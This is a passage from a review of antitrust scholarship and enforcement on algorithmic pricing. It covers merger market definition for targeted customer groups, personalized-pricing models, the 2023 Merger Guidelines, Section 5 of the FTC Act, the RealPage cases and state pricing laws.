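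Deng and Hernández think the real number of markets will often be much smaller. It depends on how well the traits explain differences in what customers will pay, and whether the algorithm can exploit those differences. If the 81 combinations amount to three levels of willingness to pay, a seller has reason to set at most three prices. The agencies can also use one market to rule out problems in another. If a merger causes no problem in one area, it should cause none in a second area that has the same sellers plus an extra shop. Long lists of markets also have precedent, since the Justice Department considered more than 50 when Waste Management bought Advanced Disposal Services.

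Finding the groups is harder when the algorithm forms them itself. Deng and Hernández would start with the company's ordinary business documents and interviews with its pricing team, who should know what data the program uses. Economists can also compare the program's input data with the prices it set to find which traits are associated with higher prices. Techniques for explaining AI decisions may also help.

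However, current prices can fail to reveal the group most vulnerable to a price increase after a merger. In the car-owner example, competition between the two online sellers may keep prices low for shoppers without cars before the merger. The software would then charge them the same prices as other shoppers, so the price data would not show a separate group. Charging them more becomes profitable only after the sellers merge.

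Another of Deng and Hernández's suggestions could help with this. If one merging firm's algorithm uses the other's prices, economists could remove that competitor from the inputs and see whether the recommended price rises. They could do this separately for different kinds of customer. The result would be more convincing if the algorithm had been trained on data from markets with and without the other firm, and if managers usually followed its recommendations. If separating shoppers by car ownership had never been useful for setting prices, the algorithm might still need retraining before it did so.

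### How small a group can be

A court may act to protect even a small group of customers, as a South African merger case shows. The main example in *Price Discrimination in Merger Review in South Africa* (Leuner, 2025) is Mediclinic's attempt to buy a hospital business that charged lower tariffs. Only 100 to 200 of its patients a year, or 2 to 4 percent, were uninsured, and they had no medical scheme to negotiate for them. The Competition Tribunal blocked the merger in 2019 because of its effect on this group. An appeal court allowed it, but in 2021 the Constitutional Court held that the appeal court had applied the wrong test.

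Leuner concludes that harm to such a small group would probably not have been enough if the patients had not been vulnerable, or if the service had been less important than health care. On those criteria, shoppers who cannot reach a supermarket would have a good claim to protection, but conservative buyers of most products would not. The American agencies normally act on harm in any relevant market and do not apply these criteria. Their approach protects people whether or not a court finds them sympathetic, but the agencies must then decide which of many small harms are worth pursuing.

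Leuner also goes beyond McSweeny and O'Dea by arguing that a merger could harm customers without adding to the firm's market power. Two firms that combine their data may get better at recognising which customers will pay more, even if those customers have as many sellers to choose from as before. Leuner bases this on the Constitutional Court's finding that the law does not require a price rise to come from a change in market shares. The Tribunal applied similar reasoning when it blocked Sasol from selling its sodium cyanide business to Draslovka. The sale would not have removed a competitor, but Draslovka would have paid more for inputs than Sasol's own business did, and gold mines would then have paid more for the cyanide. Leuner extends this reasoning to combining customer data, which neither case involved.

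Merging firms in the United States have used a similar argument in their defence. Deng and Hernández describe a dispute over a hospital merger near Chicago, where the merged firm used a "learning about demand" defence. It argued that prices had gone up because it understood better what its services were worth to buyers, not because it faced less competition. Two economists criticised that explanation on the facts of the case, but Deng and Hernández think it might be more persuasive for firms with large amounts of data and good algorithms. So the same evidence could count against a merger in South Africa and in favour of one in the United States.

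Combining data could raise or lower prices. Deng and Hernández note that the merged firm might discover customers who will pay more and raise their prices, or customers who will buy only at a lower price and offer them one. It might also compete harder for customers whom a rival expects to keep.

### Personalized pricing can make competition stronger

That last possibility is part of a wider argument that personalized pricing often benefits customers. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, explain this argument with a well-known model by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives. In the model, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread evenly between them. Travelling the whole street costs a customer $10, and the shops have no costs. If each shop has to charge everybody the same price, both charge $10.

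If the shops can see where each customer lives, they compete for each one separately. The farther shop will cut its price to zero if it has to. The nearer shop can charge only as much as its location saves the customer, which is $5 for somebody a quarter of the way along the street and nothing for somebody in the middle. Nobody pays more than $10, and the average price falls to $5.

Rhodes and Zhou show that the result does not always hold. If most customers live near the middle, then the single price is below $10, and personalized pricing makes those near the ends pay more. Under a fairly mild assumption about how preferences vary, customers as a whole still gain if everyone would have bought something at the single price. If many would have bought nothing, personalized pricing can leave customers worse off overall. They can also do worse when only some firms have the data than when all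 or none do.

Even where this argument holds, it does not count against defining narrower markets. Customers in the street model pay less because a second seller is trying to win them. If the shops merge, the owner can charge each customer as much as the product is worth to them. Customers without cars would face the same problem if the online sellers merged, while drivers could still go to a shop. A group that benefits more from competition over individual prices can therefore lose more when its two best options combine.

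A better reason for caution is that sellers may not set prices this finely. Antonie and colleagues, who work at an economic consultancy, found that individual prices still appear uncommon, and that retailers show fewer consistent signs of using them than hotels and airlines. Fear of a backlash may be one reason. In 2000, Amazon apologised and refunded thousands of customers after testing different prices for DVDs. But an agency can define a narrower market without finding a separate price for every person. Two prices are enough in the car-owner example, and firms can offer them less conspicuously as a standard price and a coupon.

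### When sellers make the same mistakes

The street model assumes that both shops know exactly what each customer will pay. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) model sellers who have to guess. Two firms sell the same product, and each uses an algorithm to predict whether a customer would pay full price before deciding whether to offer a discount. If one firm wrongly withholds a discount, the other may win the sale, unless its algorithm has made the same mistake. Algorithms are more likely to share mistakes when firms train them on similar data or build them in similar ways.

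Jo and colleagues prove that, as long as both firms follow their algorithms, customers are worse off the more the two algorithms make the same errors. They also find that a firm may prefer a less accurate algorithm if it errs in the same way as its competitor's. To see why, suppose in their model that a sale earns $30 at full price and $10 with the discount, and that three quarters of customers would pay full price. Suppose also that if only one firm offers such a customer the discount, the customer buys from that firm 90 percent of the time.

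| | Same algorithm, right 60% of the time | Independent algorithms, each right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's average profit per customer | $9.00 | $8.88 |
| Customers who need the discount and get none | 40% | 9% |

Both firms earn slightly more with the worse algorithm. A firm that switched to the better one on its own would earn only about $8.25, because its competitor would then undercut it more often. Customers who cannot afford the full price lose the most. With independent algorithms, they go without the product only if both firms misjudge them.

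Jo and colleagues also tested the idea on 2018 census data from California, using predictions of whether someone earned more than $50,000 to decide who got a discount. The firms could choose between a simpler method and a more accurate one whose errors matched less across the firms. They could earn more by both choosing the simpler method when customers were sensitive to price and the full price was far above the discounted one. The census data were real, but the researchers simulated the competition and set the two prices in advance. They describe the model as an illustration of what could happen and leave evidence from real markets to later work.

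The model does not include mergers, but it suggests another way a merger could hurt a small group. If two sellers use different algorithms and the merged firm keeps only one, a customer whom that algorithm misjudges loses a second chance at a discount. Customers may also have less protection than the number of remaining sellers suggests. Three sellers that buy their predictions from the same data company could all refuse the same person a discount, so the agencies would need to check where each seller's predictions come from as well as count the sellers.

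## How agencies and scholars took up the article's proposals

At least three later works cite McSweeny and O'Dea's article, but only Deng and Hernández's makes substantial use of it, basing much of its discussion of market definition on the car-owner example. They wrote in 2022 because antitrust specialists had discussed algorithmic collusion and price discrimination at length but had paid much less attention to mergers.

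The other two cite the article in passing, and neither cites it for its argument about mergers. *Competitive Implications of Pricing Algorithms Under the United States Antitrust Laws* (Sutton, Donahue and colleagues, 2024) uses it to support the point that software can stabilise a price-fixing agreement by exposing cheats sooner. Ogilvie-Thompson, who spells the name "McSweeney", quotes its first page in a footnote about the general risks, but credits Mazumdar instead on Section 5.

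Some writers cite McSweeny's Oxford speech, which is free on the FTC's website. Brattle's *Price Bots* (2021) quotes the speech's list of three concerns. Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), which discusses software used to price apartments, cites the speech near the start.

### McSweeny's later writing

McSweeny left the FTC in 2018 and became a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling. That November she wrote *Antitrust enforcers need reinforcements to keep pace with algorithms* for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. She argued that collusion is unlikely if prices are truly personalized, because firms could hardly discipline a competitor that cheats. When every customer gets a different price, competitors can't easily tell whether a low price is a secret discount or what the software normally charges that customer.

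The 2017 article's two proposals will therefore often apply to different markets. If sellers set a separate price for each customer, the agencies have a weaker case that a merger will lead to coordination and a stronger case for defining a narrow market. However, sellers might still coordinate on a list price and personalize only the discounts, or they might avoid competing for each other's customers, which is easier to check when software can identify those customers.

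In 2018, McSweeny was mainly concerned about whether the agencies had the expertise to recognise collusion by software. The FTC's technology research office was part of its consumer protection bureau, and she wanted an independent office, or even a Bureau of Technology, that would also support competition work. The FTC set up a separate Office of Technology in 2023. Her piece did not discuss mergers or Section 5.

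McSweeny returned to the subject in 2024 with *Competition & Collusion in a World of Algorithmic Pricing*, written with three co-authors for the *CPI Antitrust Chronicle*. The paper opens by noting that courts have long assessed pricing software using conventional antitrust principles, and adds that advances in AI are making these tools more accessible and capable.

### The 2023 Merger Guidelines

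The agencies began to revise their merger guidelines in January 2022 with a public inquiry whose topics included digital markets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Gal and Rubinfeld responded with a comment, *Revising the U.S. DOJ-FTC Horizontal Merger Guidelines*, urging the agencies to consider pricing algorithms. The agencies published a draft in July 2023 and the final version that December. McSweeny and nine colleagues summarised the draft in *U.S. Antitrust Agencies Propose Major Changes to Merger Guidelines* (2023).

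The final Guidelines' discussion of coordination lists pricing algorithms that track or predict competitors' prices among the things that can make a market easier to observe. The 2010 version covered how easily firms could see each other's prices but did not mention software. Observability is a secondary factor, while the primary ones are high concentration, past attempts to coordinate, and the loss of a maverick. An agency can therefore use pricing software as evidence, but the software does not create a presumption against a merger.

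The agencies also lowered the concentration thresholds for all markets, not only those with pricing software. They now presume harm if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30 percent of the market. A merger of two of seven equal firms raises the HHI from about 1,429 to 1,837, which meets the new test but would not have met the 2010 one. The merger from nine firms to eight, which mattered in the earlier calculation once software sped up responses, would still fall below the new thresholds.

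The Guidelines keep the 2010 version's two conditions for defining a market around targeted customers. The agencies may also define such a market when no firm is targeting those customers yet, as long as firms could do so after the merger. This helps the agencies define a market around the shoppers without cars, whom competition between the two online sellers may protect until the merger.

Both changes fit what McSweeny and O'Dea proposed, but the article may not have influenced them. Gal and Rubinfeld had made the argument about algorithms directly to the agencies, and the 2010 Guidelines already included markets for targeted customers.

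The Guidelines remained in force after the change of administration in 2025. That February, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson announced that they "are in effect" (Axinn, *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*), and the Justice Department kept them too (Reed Smith, *New FTC and DOJ Leadership Somewhat Surprisingly Sticks With 2023 Merger Guidelines*). In January 2026, an FTC lawyer said the Guidelines were helping the agency assess mergers involving AI (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

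The 2023 Merger Guidelines do not bind judges. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) said it was too early to know how much they would change courts' analysis. By October 2025, no court had issued a written opinion in a merger challenge that the agencies had brought and litigated under the new administration. It was also unclear whether the agencies' new leaders would use the Guidelines' more novel theories.

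### Section 5 and "a guy named Bob"

McSweeny and O'Dea's claim that Section 5 may be the only current tool against individual instances of algorithmic collusion makes most sense when two firms use separate pricing programs. Suppose the programs learn to keep prices high and the firms have no plans to merge. The Sherman Act requires an agreement and the Clayton Act requires a merger, so neither applies. The agencies said in their 2017 note to the OECD that firms that independently adopt similar algorithms are unlikely to be liable, even if the algorithms make interdependent pricing more likely.

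Ohlhausen thought existing law could handle most of these concerns. In her May 2017 talk, she described a desert town in 1970 with three petrol stations, where one owner raises his price by five cents every Monday from six to ten in the morning. If the other owners decide on their own to follow his increases, that is lawful tacit collusion. It would remain lawful if they bought binoculars to read each other's signs, and she thought the same was true of software.

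She did say that the binoculars would become "part of the calculus" when the agencies evaluated later mergers in that market. She agreed with McSweeny on that point, but they disagreed, mainly about whether the law should do anything in the meantime.

As a test for competitors that use the same supplier, Ohlhausen proposed replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob is not allowed to collect every firm's confidential pricing strategy and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably is not either. *What About Bob?*, which she later wrote with co-authors, describes the test as widely cited. The test does not help when each firm uses its own algorithm and the algorithms do not communicate with each other.

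Mazumdar wanted Section 5 to cover that case. Her 2022 article opens with a biology textbook about flies that two Amazon sellers had priced by formula in 2011. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

and it eventually reached $23,698,655.93. At that rate, a $35 book would get there in about eight weeks. The sellers had probably just failed to check their software, but the case shows that two programs can push up a price without any agreement.

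Mazumdar proposed treating pricing algorithms as public announcements. The FTC would first ask whether collusion would be profitable in the market. It would then look for "plus factors", conduct that is hard to explain unless firms are coordinating. Finding both would count towards treating the algorithm as an invitation to collude, which Section 5 of the FTC Act bans even if nobody accepts. This works best for a program that raises its price and then checks whether competitors follow. It is less convincing for programs like those in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, which learned through trial and error to punish price cuts, because it is hard to identify which one made the invitation.

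The courts are a bigger obstacle. Ogilvie-Thompson discusses two appeals court decisions. In *Boise Cascade* (1980), the court held that without evidence of an overt agreement to avoid price competition, the FTC had to prove that a pricing system had actually fixed or stabilised prices. In *du Pont* (1984), another court required some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. Ogilvie-Thompson thinks the FTC could meet the second test by showing that a program's prices make sense only if competitors charge similar prices. But that is also true of ordinary tacit collusion, which the *du Pont* court held lawful, and most firms could say they bought the software to respond to costs and demand.

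The FTC largely stopped bringing price-fixing cases under Section 5 alone after losing such cases in the 1980s, and in 2015 it adopted a policy of preferring the older statutes. It withdrew that policy in 2021. The policy statement that replaced it in November 2022 took a much broader view of Section 5 and listed practices that facilitate tacit coordination among its examples of unfair methods, which is close to the use McSweeny and O'Dea had in mind. However, a policy statement is only the FTC's reading of the law, and the two appeals court decisions still stand.

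The FTC's 2023 complaint against Amazon is a more direct test. The FTC alleged that an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie predicted which price increases other online stores would follow, raised those prices, and kept them high once the others had followed. It charged this as a standalone violation of Section 5, without alleging an agreement with the other stores. In 2024 a judge allowed the charge to proceed. An FTC win would support McSweeny and O'Dea's view of Section 5, although a case about one firm that deliberately exploits its competitors' reactions is easier to bring than one about programs that learned to coordinate on their own.

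Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the provision's usefulness also depends on who runs the commission. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision weakened the FTC's independence and left the agency as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is.

### RealPage and the limits of the Sherman Act

The best-known American dispute over pricing software falls under the Sherman Act instead. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Sethi reports that a RealPage executive, asked about the software's role in a 14.5 percent rise in Nashville's rents, replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly."

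Sutton and colleagues describe how more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage and its clients became a single case in Tennessee. The Justice Department backed the tenants in November 2023. In its brief, it quoted Ohlhausen's line about Bob, which came from a talk that also called some of the concerns about algorithms "a bit alarmist". The judge allowed the main claims to proceed. The most persuasive evidence of an agreement was that each landlord had given RealPage its private data knowing that competitors had to do the same. Courts treat ordinary price fixing as automatically illegal, but the judge declined to do so here, so the tenants would have to prove that the arrangement harmed competition.

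Plaintiffs have done worse when they could not show this kind of exchange. In October 2023, a judge in a case about Las Vegas hotels found that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the hotels agreed to use the same algorithm or had to accept its prices. Another judge dismissed a similar hotel case in July 2025, as Patterson Belknap's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing Cases Reflect Exacting Pleading Standard* (2025) explains.

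The Justice Department also sued RealPage itself in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under the settlement, RealPage's software may not use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models must be at least a year old. A monitor checks compliance. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026) lists the case among those that show what conduct enforcers are likely to pursue.

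So the agencies had an alternative to Section 5 where competitors shared data through one supplier. The settlement also bears on Breyer's objection that courts have no workable remedy for tacit collusion. It restricts the software's inputs, so no judge has to work out the competitive rent. Ogilvie-Thompson suggests similar orders for competitors that use separate programs, such as barring the programs from using competitors' prices, limiting how often they can change a price, or requiring tests in a simulated market. But a program that cannot use competitors' prices cannot match their price cuts, and the agencies told the OECD that rapid responses to competitors are generally good for competition.

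In 2017, the year McSweeny and O'Dea's article appeared, the Justice Department reviewed RealPage's purchase of Lease Rent Options, its main competitor in rent-setting software, and allowed it. McSweeny and O'Dea were mostly concerned with mergers between firms that use pricing software, but a merger between two suppliers can leave many competing landlords using the same supplier without changing the number of landlords.

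In March 2025 the Justice Department argued that competitors' use of shared pricing tools may violate the Sherman Act, according to Mintz's *DOJ Reaffirms Stance on Algorithmic Price Fixing* (2025). Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the two federal antitrust agencies asked for comments in February 2026 on new guidance about collaboration between competitors, including algorithmic pricing.

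### State laws and the surveillance pricing study

States have started to write their own rules. In October 2025 California passed a law limiting common pricing algorithms, meaning those that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. The law bans using them as part of a conspiracy and bans coercing another firm into adopting the prices they recommend. It also makes it easier to start a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

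New York's law covers only residential rents. Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that landlords there may not set rents or lease terms based on recommendations from software "performing a coordinating function". Several cities passed similar bans in 2024 and 2025.

These laws deal mostly with the problem in RealPage, where competitors use the same supplier. They do little about two firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high, and McSweeny and O'Dea's claim about Section 5 is still strongest in that case.

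Other state proposals concern personalized pricing. *Personalized Pricing: What Business Lawyers Need to Know* (2026) counts more than 35 bills on algorithmic pricing in January and February 2026, but only New York had by then passed a law on using consumer data to set prices. That law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A merger investigator could learn from the notice that a seller personalizes prices, but not which customers pay more.

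The FTC has also studied what it calls surveillance pricing. In 2024 it ordered eight firms, including Mastercard and several suppliers of pricing tools, to explain their products. In January 2025 its staff published preliminary findings that sellers could use details such as a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements to target individuals with different prices. Ferguson, who became chairman that month, had voted against releasing the findings. Freshfields' *2026 Enforcement Priority* notes that they raised concerns about the use of such detailed and sensitive data.

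The findings support McSweeny and O'Dea's claim that sellers can buy tools to identify groups of ordinary shoppers, which is one part of their case for narrower markets. But staff used hypothetical examples to protect the companies' confidential information, and did not measure how many people had paid more. To define a market for shoppers without cars, the agencies would still need evidence from the merging firms.
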